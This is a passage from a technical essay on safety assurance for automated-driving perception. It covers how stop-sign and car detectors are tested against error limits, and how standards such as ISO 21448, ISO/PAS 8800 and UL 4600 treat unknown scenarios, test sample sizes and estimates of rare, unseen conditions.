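But a network can reach 0.90 and still break the original requirements. Suppose it detects the sign in 90% of the frames that contain one, never reports a false sign, and misses the other 10% at any confidence threshold. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and counts as zero beyond it, so the area under the curve is

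AP = (1 × 0.90) + (0 × 0.10) = 0.90

This network meets the derived requirement while missing twice as many frames as the 95% requirement allows. Common ways of computing the score don't change the result. The PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark samples the curve at 11 values of recall, as Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) explain in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*. That would give this network 0.909. MSCOCO uses 101 values, which would give 0.901 if the boxes are accurate. The paper also compares a detector that finds half the objects with no false detections to one that finds them all but adds a near-duplicate of each. Both have an average precision of 0.5.

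Raising the limit to 0.95 would rule out the network in the calculation, but it wouldn't guarantee 95% recall on the road. Average precision covers every confidence threshold, while the vehicle uses only one. As Oksuz and colleagues note, the score depends on the order of the detections, not on their confidence values. A network could therefore have a perfect score and still assign half the real signs a confidence too low for the vehicle to act on.

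A network can also exceed the limit on false detections and still have a high average precision. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images that contain a stop sign and 1,000 that don't. A network finds every real sign but also reports a sign in 100 of the images without one. That 10% rate is ten times the limit, yet the average precision is still above 0.95, even if the network is more confident about the false signs than about any real one. Low-confidence duplicates of a correct box don't lower the score either, according to *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023).

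Hawkins also doesn't specify how much a detected box must overlap the labelled one, so a detection could pass with a position error much larger than the 1.2 metres the requirement allows. Under the common 50% rule, a centred box with half the true area would pass. If the vehicle estimated distance from the sign's apparent size, that box would make a sign 60 metres away appear to be about 85 metres away.

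The Hawkins guide states that a developer must justify the claim that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, but it doesn't provide the justification. For position, it suggests showing that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. However, to rely on the overlap test, a developer has to show the converse, that every box that breaks the 1.2-metre limit also has too little overlap.

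Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues write that a single value can rarely serve as a performance threshold for safety, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. In their version, engineers choose between candidate networks by plotting missed and false detections separately. In the guide, engineers plot mean average precision instead, although the guide's aim is the best trade-off between the two kinds of error.

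A later York paper, *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), keeps the limits separate. It starts from the requirement that a vehicle leave its safe area less than once in 100 million hours, and derives requirements for the vehicle's lane-marking detector. Recall must exceed 0.910 and precision 0.995, with a further limit on position error. The detector also must not miss a marking for 94 or more frames in a row, because a percentage of frames can hide persistent misses.

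Even these numbers depend partly on judgement. One of Shahbeigi and colleagues' calculations, which accounts for errors that persist from frame to frame, requires an accuracy of at least 0.973. After considering other safeguards and offline test results, they settle on 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. But readers can see and dispute that choice because each limit has its own derivation.

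### Weather, light and the German images

The stop-sign score must also hold under a list of conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

This list makes it harder to pass by testing only in good weather. However, the requirement that the score hold "over the features and ranges of variability" could mean a separate score for each condition or one score for all of them together. If half-hidden signs make up 2% of the test images and the network misses all of them but finds every other sign, the combined score is 0.98 even though the score for half-hidden signs is zero.

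The guide then sets five requirements for the data.

| Data requirement | How the example meets it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera has comparable performance and the same resolution | The guide doesn't compare the cameras' mounting positions |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | The team removes irrelevant signs from German images | Signs found only in the UK are still missing |
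| Each box contains the whole sign, even if part is hidden | Labelling staff receive training, and the team checks random samples | The guide gives no error rate |
| Every sign in the UK regulations has an equal number of samples | The team merges wildlife warnings and discards surplus speed-limit images | Nobody can score each wildlife sign separately |
| The data include every viable combination of conditions | The team adds synthetic images after finding too few with heavy rain | Enough images of each condition may not mean enough of each combination |

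The conditions form 1,728 combinations, although some may be impossible on a real road. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes. One image of every combination for every class would take 74,304 images, before the team set any aside for testing.

Hawkins doesn't name the dataset, but its size matches the public German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) reports that the benchmark has 51,840 images in 43 classes and that its training images come in groups of 30, each group showing one physical sign. If all of Hawkins's images are grouped this way, they show only about 1,700 signs, an average of 40 per class. The team sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal tests. Unless the team keeps each group together, many of the same signs will appear in both the training and test images.

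Balancing the 43 classes also doesn't improve coverage of signs outside them. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a synthetic dataset, has 211 classes of German traffic sign, including the benchmark's 43, so a developer could have equal counts for those 43 and no images of the other 168.

### What the wildlife merger hides

The team merges the wildlife warning signs into one class because it has too few images of each kind. But the original requirement is for an equal number of samples of each sign in the regulations, and the merged class covers several signs.

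Suppose the merged class has 400 images of deer signs, 80 of cattle signs and 20 of toad signs. The network recognises every deer and cattle sign but misses every toad sign. Recall is then 96% for the merged class and zero for toad signs. If the labels record only "wildlife", an engineer can't calculate recall for toad signs without relabelling the images. The engineer also can't tell how often the network confuses cattle signs with deer signs, or whether new training images have improved its recognition of toad signs.

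Merging the signs into one class can still make sense for the network's output if the vehicle responds to all wildlife warnings in the same way, as with the grouping by legal duties described earlier. In the guide, however, the team merges them because it has too few images, and Hawkins doesn't discuss whether the signs call for the same response. The team could have kept the specific labels for testing even if the vehicle used only the broad class.

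Developers can also balance the training data without merging classes. *Synset Signset Germany* provides 500 synthetic images of each sign, including 45 kinds of danger sign. A model trained on all its classes scored 99.6% on the full synthetic dataset, although that doesn't show how well it would recognise real signs. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* describes adding altered copies to small classes and cutting large ones so that each has 400 training samples. The test set kept its original proportions, and the main score gave every class equal weight. Under either method, a rare sign would still have few real images, but its results could be seen separately from those of other signs.

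### Verification and the haze result

People who didn't help develop the network create the verification dataset. They add images at the extremes of the listed conditions and images of combinations that human drivers or earlier automated systems find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where they can't obtain real photographs, they alter existing ones. This clearly improves on testing with more ordinary driving data, but the guide doesn't report separate scores for the added combinations.

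The example covers fog in the most detail because fog is especially difficult for the vehicle's sensors. The network is meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Hawkins reports that the selected network had a mean average precision of at least 0.90 at haze levels up to 0.5.

The haze scale comes from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, a tool that finds how much blur, haze or contrast change an image classifier can tolerate. It blends each pixel with a single haze colour:

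new pixel = (1 − ε) × original pixel + ε × haze colour

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is one solid colour. At 0.5, the contrast between any two pixels is halved. The formula reduces contrast equally for signs at 10 metres and 80 metres, although real fog obscures distant objects more. Paterson, Wu and colleagues describe the formula as a simplification and ε as a proxy for the haze's density.

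The result doesn't show that the network matches a human driver, because the guide doesn't report how well people see signs at the same haze level. The guide also doesn't relate 0.5 to the "high" fog in the list of conditions. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues call their version of the graph an "illustrative example" and add that 0.5 would support the safety argument only if it exceeded the haze expected in normal operation. The guide reports a numerical result only for haze.

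Paterson, Wu and colleagues tested six networks on seven German speed-limit signs, and their results show why a developer should examine each class as haze increases. Of the two most accurate networks, one coped better with haze on one class and the other on a different class. Both seemed almost immune to haze on a third class because they assigned a completely blank image to that class, so they were "correct" even when the sign had disappeared. A test of stop-sign recall in fog would therefore need a matching test for false detections in foggy images without a sign.

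Hawkins suggests that if a network passes only up to a certain level of fog, engineers could renegotiate its requirements so that it has to work only up to that level. After they integrate the AI system into the larger system, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires them to confirm that it meets its original safety requirements. If they measured the 95% detection rate directly at that stage, they would catch the network that finds only 90% of the signs. The worked example in the guide ends before that test.

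## Testing whether a target holds under each known condition

In the BSI example, the stop-sign network met its target up to a set level of haze, but the guide gave no figures for rain, glare or darkness. A taxi company has the same gap if its detector has met its error limit only in clear daylight. The company needs test results from dusk before relying on that limit at dusk.

### What each standard requires of the tests

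Clause 9 of ISO 21448 covers the verification and validation strategy. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a developer must justify the test methods as suitable for showing that the vehicle meets its acceptance criteria. The methods must also provide "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", including known and unknown scenarios, but this wording doesn't specify how much coverage is sufficient.

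Clause 10, on known scenarios, has separate subclauses for verifying the sensors, the planning algorithm, the actuators and the integrated system. ISO's table of contents shows only about a page for sensing verification. The standard's introduction gives examples of test methods, including injecting potential triggering conditions and running simulations with the real software or hardware in the loop. For the taxi, a tester could add a wheelchair user behind a van to a simulated street at dusk, then stage the same scene on a test track.

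Hodge and colleagues describe this work as boundary testing, in which the tester looks for the point where a system changes between safe and failing. The tester might dim the simulated street step by step until the taxi no longer brakes for the wheelchair user. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and test for unknown ones statistically.

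Clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the same work for an AI system, with test cases across the input space. Abbaspour and colleagues quote its definition of verification as confirmation, "through the provision of objective evidence", that a system fulfils specified requirements. Hodge and colleagues find that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open how developers should verify and quantify those requirements in practice.

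The duty to report requirements that hold in only part of the input space matters most at this stage. If a supplier's detector stays within its limit in daylight but exceeds it at dusk, the supplier has to tell the team building the taxi. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on battery software, describes the next step as repeated feedback between the AI system and the larger system's safety concept. It is one of the few published applications of that process. The taxi team might lower the speed at dusk or ask for a better detector.

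UL 4600 requires evidence for claims about sensing, perception and machine learning, but *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* found that it does not prescribe how to run a perception test. The false negative and false positive rates it requires could come from any mix of conditions. The *Review* contrasts UL 4600 with a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which describes tests for detecting small targets such as pedestrians near the edge of the sensors' field of view. ANSI's listing of the third edition of UL 4600 describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

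None of this establishes when a result from one condition counts as evidence about another. According to Patel and Jung, the statistical example in Annex C of ISO 21448 assumes a single environment. They designed an experiment to test what happens when the environment changes.

### Moving a threshold into a new condition

Patel and Jung's detector finds cars in lidar data. It combines four neural networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, and reports a car when at least three of them produce overlapping boxes. Two indicators show how uncertain each detection is. The spatial indicator rises as the networks' boxes differ more in position and size, and the existence indicator rises as the networks' confidence that a car is present falls. The system rejects detections above an uncertainty threshold and passes the rest to the planner.

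Because ISO 21448 leaves "performance targets" undefined, Patel and Jung defined their own. For each frame, they calculate the share of accepted detections that are wrong. The average of this share over all frames must not exceed a limit α. Before calculating any results, they set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. They also set exploratory limits of 5% and 10% to see where the data would allow a decision.

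Patel and Jung select the threshold in one condition, such as clear weather. They start with the strictest candidate, loosen it step by step, and keep the last value that passes a statistical test before the first failure. This method, Learn then Test, ensures with at least 95% probability that the error share is within the limit, but only for data like those used for the selection. They therefore apply the same threshold, unchanged, in a second condition, such as rain, and use a 95% confidence interval for the error share there to decide the outcome.

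| Outcome | Example interval for a 1% limit | What Patel and Jung recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | 0.2% to 0.8% | Use the threshold if enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | 1.5% to 4% | Choose a new threshold, add a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle, or restrict its function or ODD |
| Not determined | 0.3% to 3% | Record more independent data and treat the condition as not verified |

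If no candidate threshold passes in the first condition, the developer has none to transfer. The developer then has to record more data in that condition or ask the vehicle team for a looser limit.

Patel and Jung used two public driving datasets. The KITTI validation set has 3,769 frames from 45 drives, and the nuScenes set has 6,019 frames from 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. They moved thresholds between near and far cars on each dataset, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two datasets. Switching datasets also involved a separately trained detector, so that comparison served as a control. They left out night recordings so that the rain frames would not also be darker.

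Testing each change in both directions gives eight transfers. No threshold passed at the 0.1% or 0.01% limit, so three limits remained. Eight transfers, two indicators, three limits and five random splits of the data give 240 outcomes.

### Counting frames or recordings

The test decided 168 of the 240 outcomes when each frame was counted as independent evidence. At the 1% limit, only the transfer of the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI was "not applicable" in all five divisions of the data. Two changes of distance failed in some divisions, but no change of weather failed in any. At the 10% limit, moving a threshold into rain or to distant cars failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator. Moving it the other way always passed.

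But frames from one recording are not independent. Consecutive annotated nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same position. When Patel and Jung counted recordings instead of frames, the test was conclusive for only five of the 240 outcomes, all of them "applicable" on nuScenes at the 10% limit. At the 1% limit, the test was inconclusive about whether any threshold still worked.

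Dividing the frames at random also caused the leakage described earlier, because frames from the same recording ended up in both the selection and test data. Patel and Jung therefore ran a third version that kept each recording together but still counted frames. Transfers that had failed in at least four of five divisions did so again, so the overlap between selection and test data doesn't explain those failures. However, the frame count still overstates how certain the failures are.

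Patel and Jung count recordings rather than frames unless somebody shows that the frames are independent, which seems the right default for a safety case. This discards the variation within each recording, and a car driving through a town for 20 seconds does see more than one situation. However, several nuScenes recordings can come from the same drive and share its vehicle, day and weather, so there could be even fewer independent cases than recordings.

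A threshold could also pass the test while rejecting most correct detections. At the 1% limit, transferred thresholds with an "applicable" outcome kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and some kept almost none. This is possible because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors, so even a detector that reported nothing would meet the limit.

This loss came mainly from the 1% limit, which was very demanding for this detector, rather than from the transfer. Even thresholds selected in the condition where the system used them kept a median of at most 33%. On nuScenes, the four networks together matched only 39.8% of the labelled cars before applying any threshold. If a threshold kept 29% of those, the planner would receive about 12% of the labelled cars. The second target for missed objects, mentioned earlier, would expose this loss.

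### Why the summary score did not fall in rain

Researchers often summarise an uncertainty indicator with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Patel and Jung compared AUROC with other changes in four transfers that failed.

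| Change of condition and indicator | AUROC | Share of all detections that were wrong | Further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI, spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% | None reported |
| Near to far, nuScenes, spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% | None reported |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes, existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% | Wrong detections spread differently over frames |
| nuScenes to KITTI, spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% | Lower uncertainty values on KITTI |

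AUROC fell for distant cars but rose slightly in rain, where the threshold exceeded the 10% limit. AUROC measures how well wrong detections are separated from correct ones, regardless of how many there are of each. In rain, the threshold accepted nearly the same fraction of wrong detections as in clear weather, and nearly the same fraction of correct ones. But a larger share of the incoming detections was wrong, so the threshold accepted more errors.

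The published figures are enough to check this. In clear weather, 12% of all accepted detections were wrong, which is odds of 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. If the threshold accepts the same fractions as before, those odds should rise in proportion to the odds among all detections:

0.136 × (0.42/0.58) ÷ (0.33/0.67) ≈ 0.200

Odds of 0.200 correspond to a share of 16.7%, close to the 17% measured in rain. The larger number of wrong detections therefore accounts for nearly all of the rise.

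The target itself uses an average over frames, which rose further, from 9% to 17%. Every frame has equal weight, so one wrong detection out of two accepted in a frame counts as 50%, while one out of 20 counts as 5%. A wrong detection therefore raises the average more when the frame contains few other cars.

The threshold set on nuScenes failed on KITTI for a different reason. The indicator separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI, but its values were lower there for correct detections too, with a median of 0.12 instead of 0.23. The threshold was therefore too loose, and it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

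These results don't prove that rain caused the errors, because the rain recordings also differ in location and traffic. Their labels also don't distinguish falling rain from a wet road. The AUROC in rain was calculated from only 24 recordings and has no confidence interval, so its small rise may be noise. Still, calculating AUROC requires labelled rain data, and anyone who has those labels can report the error share directly.

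### How many recordings one condition needs

Patel and Jung calculate the least data that could ever show a limit to be met. Suppose each recording either contains an error or doesn't, and the true share with an error is just above α. The probability that n independent recordings contain no errors is then about (1 − α)ⁿ. For an error-free test to count as evidence, this probability must be no higher than the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion, δ′:

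n ≥ ln δ′ / ln(1 − α)

The interval in the test has two ends, and each gets half of the 5% error probability, so δ′ is 0.025. For a 1% limit,

n ≥ ln 0.025 / ln 0.99 ≈ 367.04

or 368 recordings without a single error. Selecting the threshold takes at least another 299, at δ′ = 0.05, and these must be different recordings.

The nuScenes validation set has 24 daytime rain recordings, and each test part contained 9 to 12 of them. By the same formula, twelve error-free recordings could show only that the error share is below about 26%, and nine could show only that it is below about 34%. Even if the detector made no errors in rain, the test parts were too small to show that it met a 10% limit, let alone a 1% limit.

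At the nuScenes proportion of rain, a developer would need about 4,200 recordings of 20 seconds, or only 23 hours of footage, to obtain the 667 rain recordings for selection and testing. But the rain recordings should come from separate drives, on different streets and in different weather, and those take much longer to organise.

If one recording in the test contains an error, the required number of recordings rises from 368 to 555, by an exact binomial calculation. The number also rises when a safety case relies on several conditions at once, because the error probability has to be divided among them. With ten conditions, δ′ falls to 0.0025, and each condition needs 597 error-free recordings, or 5,970 in all. ISO/PAS 8800 notes that estimating how often an error occurs takes a sufficient number of samples, so a developer could reasonably include this calculation in the recording plan.

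All of this concerned cars, the class with the most annotations in both datasets. A rare class has far less data. By the same formula, the taxi fleet in the earlier calculation would need more than seven years, instead of six, to support a 1% limit on missed wheelchair users. If one encounter in ten happened at dusk, supporting the same limit for dusk alone would take over 70 years. In practice, a company would have to stage most of these scenes, with enough different people, wheelchairs and streets for the results to count as independent.

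### Detectors on difficult images and stop signs

Other studies from 2026 measure more conditions but give less attention to whether the sample supports a firm conclusion. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares ten general-purpose models that handle images and text, all available by the end of 2025, with two specialised detectors, YOLOv5 and RT-DETRv4. It tests them on PeSOTIF, a collection of 1,126 difficult traffic images. Some show natural rain, snow, haze or glare, some have artificial disturbances such as synthetic glare, and others show unusual objects such as overturned trucks.

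Over the whole collection, Google's Gemini 3 had a mean average precision of 0.695 at the usual 50% overlap, higher than either specialised detector. When the score included stricter overlaps as well, RT-DETRv4 was slightly ahead, at 0.420 to 0.407. But the ranking depended on the condition: Gemini 3 led on natural disturbances and unusual objects, while on artificial disturbances YOLOv5 had the highest average precision and RT-DETRv4 the highest recall. A developer who chose a detector by its overall score would therefore get one that another detector outperforms under some conditions.

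The results also depended on how the team prepared the images. They had drawn ruler marks along the edges to help the general-purpose models give coordinates. Without these marks, Gemini 3's score fell from 0.695 to 0.525, and RT-DETRv4 beat every general-purpose model. A test result under a listed condition applies to the complete processing chain, and changing any part of that chain is a reason to test again.

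For rare classes, the test's main weakness is its labels. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to use eleven classes, including cars, people, riders and traffic cones, but no animals. A donkey on the road could affect the score only if a model mistook it for one of those classes. The general-purpose models might well recognise a donkey, but that would not improve their score. These models were also too slow for real-time driving, so Zhou and colleagues suggest using them as a second check on difficult scenes.

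In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran five detectors on stop signs in a simulator and made a qualitative comparison with real video. They averaged the detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present, counting any confidence below 0.20 as zero. The average had to reach a set level while the car still had room to stop.

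That distance depends on the weather. For a speed s in kilometres per hour, a reaction time r in seconds and a friction coefficient f, they use

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

At 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Rain can make a sign harder to detect, and the car must also detect it from about twice as far away. A target that specifies the same detection distance in all weather does not account for the longer stopping distance.

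Fog and low sun reduced the detectors' performance most. Partly hiding the sign increased the disagreement between them, and combining this with bad weather made the results worse. This supports testing combinations such as the wheelchair user behind a van at dusk. However, the average confidence can hide a miss. If four detectors are 90% confident and the fifth misses the sign, the average is still 72%, but a car that runs only the fifth detector would miss it. Vassilev and colleagues also report the spread between the detectors, which would show the disagreement.

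### A single noise limit for every manoeuvre

Averages cause a similar problem in path planning. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an Nvidia driving model that plans a path directly from camera images and generates a text explanation of its choice. They altered each of 1,996 driving clips in eight ways (four strengths of random noise, two levels of fog, a darker image and a brighter one), for a total of 15,968 runs. They considered a noise level safe if the average error in the planned path stayed within 15% of its value on clean images.

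Over all clips, the highest safe noise level was 50 on their scale. The next level tested, 70, narrowly failed. Among the clips with a known manoeuvre, the average error at that level was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre above the limit of 2.209 metres. Four of the six manoeuvres with at least 30 clips stayed within their own limits at 70. For this reason, Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the single limit conservative.

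The overall limit of 50 would allow noise that the model could not handle in the rarest manoeuvre, a small shift to the right within the lane, where the highest safe level was 30. This group had only seven clips, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat the result as a pilot finding. The other differences are also uncertain, because the 95% interval for every manoeuvre includes 50. The study therefore gives better support for checking each manoeuvre separately than for any particular limit.

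The model tolerated more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping, but its errors at stop signals were more often large. Among the runs where the altered images changed the model's explanation, 11.8% of those at stop signals fell into the two bands with the largest path errors, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. A developer who tested only the noise level at which errors began would rank these two situations in the wrong order. The bands measure the distance between planned paths, not how many runs would have ended in a collision.

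### When the outcome stays undetermined

The usual outcome for rare classes and conditions will be "not determined", because a firm conclusion needs more data than rare cases usually provide. A tester can report that result, collect more data, or recommend restricting where and when the vehicle drives.

Reporting an undetermined condition takes the least effort and should happen in every case. The supplier should report every condition for which it cannot show that the requirement holds, along with the number of independent recordings behind each result. The taxi team can then see that "no misses at dusk" came from nine encounters. A supplier might argue that the reporting duty in ISO/PAS 8800 covers only known failures, but that reading would reward suppliers for testing less.

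If a condition is common enough to seek out, as rain is, the company can collect more data to determine whether the target holds. This works less well for a strict limit on a rare combination. The company could instead rely partly on a lidar, but it would have to test the two sensors together under the same condition.

Restricting the ODD suits conditions that the vehicle can recognise. A taxi can stop taking passengers when its sensors detect heavy rain, but the developer then has to test how reliably they detect it. The developer needs the same test if the taxi uses a different uncertainty threshold in each kind of weather. But no taxi can exclude wheelchair users from a public street. The company could avoid hospitals and drive only in daylight. This would reduce the number of encounters, but not to zero, and would withdraw the service from some of the people most likely to need it.

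## Arguing about scenarios that nobody has listed

Tests under listed conditions cannot cover scenes that nobody listed, such as a firefighter backing across the road with a hose. A developer still has to argue that all such scenes together pose an acceptably small risk. The three standards require this argument in different forms.

### Three forms of argument

Clause 11 of ISO 21448 requires the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour to be "sufficiently small", according to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk, but it doesn't provide the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* notes that the sizes of the standard's four scenario areas represent numbers of scenarios,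 not risk. A team that discovers a thousand unknown scenarios may therefore have removed very little risk if each is extremely rare.

The statistical example in Annex C.6.3.2 offers limited help because it starts from a known triggering condition. Patel and Jung point out that it also assumes a single environment. A developer whose argument uses exposure to a scenario must also account for the link between that scenario and the triggering condition. Suppose a taxi meets a firefighter on foot once in 10,000 hours on average, but only at night, and a fifth of its driving is at night. The rate during night driving is then five times the average.

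UL 4600 calls for an argument about the whole vehicle, along with safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements that can show the argument to be wrong. Each SPI is tied to a claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600 mandates SPIs so that fleet data continuously validate the safety case. But UL states that the standard contains no performance or pass/fail criteria for safety, so the developer has to choose which SPI values count as violations.

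Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the assurance argument for an AI system, including quantitative targets and the evaluation of the argument. Annex B, which is informative, includes an example structure for the argument that runs about 14 pages. A subclause of Clause 14 covers the "continual, periodic re-evaluation" of the argument while the system is in use.

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) reproduce a model that divides such an argument into three claims: that the definition of the input space is sufficient, that the datasets are sufficient, and that the trained model performs well. Leaving donkeys out of the definition undermines the first claim, and the other two then rest on an incomplete definition. Nolte and colleagues add that developers can reduce uncertainty about the open world but never eliminate it, whether or not the vehicle uses AI.

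### Three hundred million hours

The most direct argument doesn't need a list at all. If the taxi drives long enough in ordinary traffic, it should meet unlisted scenes about as often as it will in service. To support a rate of harm below 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence, and with no harmful event during the test, the developer needs

τ = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁸ hours

The fleet of 1,000 taxis from the earlier calculations would need 60 years. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, similarly suggests about a billion miles of testing, or roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world, if critical mishaps are to occur no more than once in 100 million miles.

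A taxi whose true rate of harmful events is 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tenth of the limit, could still fail this test by bad luck, because it has a 26% chance of at least one such event in 3 × 10⁸ hours. After one event, the developer needs about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours in total to support the same limit, and after two, about 6.3 × 10⁸.

As in the earlier calculation, a developer can count hazardous behaviour instead of harm. If one hazardous behaviour in ten causes harm, the test shortens to 3 × 10⁷ hours. But the one-in-ten figure is an average over all scenarios, including those nobody has identified. A taxi that brakes for a plastic bag is much less likely to hurt someone than one that fails to brake for a wheelchair user, and the developer doesn't know how the unlisted scenarios are distributed between these extremes.

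Simulation produces test hours much more cheaply than real driving. However, Koopman points out in his slides that simulations and closed test tracks only test things that somebody has thought of. A simulated city without donkeys provides no evidence about how a vehicle handles donkeys, however long the simulation runs. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, found in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* that a draft of ISO 21448 gave no details on how to combine simulation with track tests and real driving. The developer therefore has to justify how many simulated hours, if any, count towards the total.

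### What an update or a new city changes

The calculation assumes that harmful events occur independently and at a constant rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that software updates and changing environments can break these assumptions, although they consider the simple model a useful approximation in practice.

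A software update changes the system whose rate of harmful events the developer is trying to measure. Suppose a company's 60,000 taxis accumulate 3 × 10⁸ hours in one year, and the company updates their software every month. Each version drives about 2.5 × 10⁷ hours. Even if no harmful events occur, these hours support an upper limit on the rate of only 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 12 times the target. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, conclude that repeating full road testing before every periodic update would probably be unaffordable.

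The earlier hours still have some value because the company can replay recorded scenes through the new detector to check that it still recognises the same people. But if the company kept only scenes that caused trouble for the old version, it won't find the scenes that the old version handled well and the new one doesn't. A replay also can't show how other road users would have responded to different driving.

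The developer could instead combine the new hours with prior knowledge about the vehicle. Zhao and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from partial prior knowledge, considers every prior distribution consistent with it, and uses the most pessimistic result. This can reduce the hours required, but the developer has to justify the prior knowledge separately. Other models extrapolate the trend in failures as engineers fix bugs. Zhao and colleagues say that these models can't be trusted in advance and are especially problematic for highly reliable software.

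The same software will encounter different scenes in a new city. Suppose the taxi misses one donkey in 100, and one miss in ten causes harm. In the first city, it encounters a donkey once in ten million hours, so donkeys add 10⁻¹⁰ harmful events per hour. In the second city, it encounters one every 1,000 hours, so they add 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 100 times the limit for all causes together. Donkeys would cause an average of only 0.03 harmful events during 3 × 10⁸ hours in the first city, so the company could complete the entire test there without noticing the problem.

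### Estimating what remains unseen

A developer can learn more from a test drive by recording which triggering conditions the taxi met and how often. From the conditions it met only once, the developer can learn about those it hasn't met yet. This idea is the basis of the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. *NOVA* (2026) gives the estimate as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size.

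Suppose the taxi drives 100,000 hours and meets 60 triggering conditions exactly once each. The estimated rate at which it will meet new conditions is

60 / 100,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

or about one every 1,670 hours.

The estimate follows from treating encounters with each condition as random events at a fixed rate λ. The probability of not meeting a condition in T hours is e^(−λT), and the probability of meeting it exactly once is λT × e^(−λT). Adding over all conditions gives

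expected number met once = sum of λT × e^(−λT)

expected rate of conditions not yet met = sum of λ × e^(−λT)

The first sum is T times the second. Dividing the number of conditions met once by the hours driven therefore gives the right answer on average, even though nobody knows the individual rates or how many conditions exist.

The estimate's accuracy also depends on how many conditions were met exactly twice. If there were 20, a common approximation for the standard error is √(60 + 2 × 20) / 100,000, or 1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The true rate is then probably between 4 and 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. A guarantee that holds for any distribution is much weaker. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimator's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n for n independent samples. If each hour is one sample, the typical error could be as large as 2.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, about four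 times the estimate.

A formula by the statistician Anne Chao uses the same two counts to give a rough minimum for the number of conditions still unseen, 60² / (2 × 20) = 90. The true number could be many thousands, with each condition far rarer. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results of the Good–Turing kind apply only to the total probability of everything unseen, not to each unseen event. The company therefore can't use the estimate to find out whether donkeys are among the missing conditions.

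It does show how far the company is from its target. If new triggering conditions appear at 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, the taxi can stay below 10⁻⁸ harmful events per hour only if at most one in 60,000 encounters with a new condition causes harm. That claim would be very hard to defend, because a triggering condition by definition contributes to hazardous behaviour.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions about the record:

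- The hours are independent and come from the same mix of roads, weather and traffic that the taxi will meet in service. If the taxi passes the same donkey five times in one afternoon, the log should count one encounter. Counting five would remove donkeys from the conditions met once and make the estimate too low.
- Engineers sort encounters into conditions consistently. If they treat a wheelchair at dusk and a wheelchair at dawn as different conditions, more conditions will appear only once and the estimate will rise.
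- The log includes repeat encounters after a fix. If engineers repair each weakness after its first appearance and then count only failures, no condition can appear twice, and every condition will look like a rare one.
- Somebody notices the condition in the first place. Conditions that leave no record add nothing to the count, so the estimate leaves them out completely.

### Completeness estimates on recorded driving

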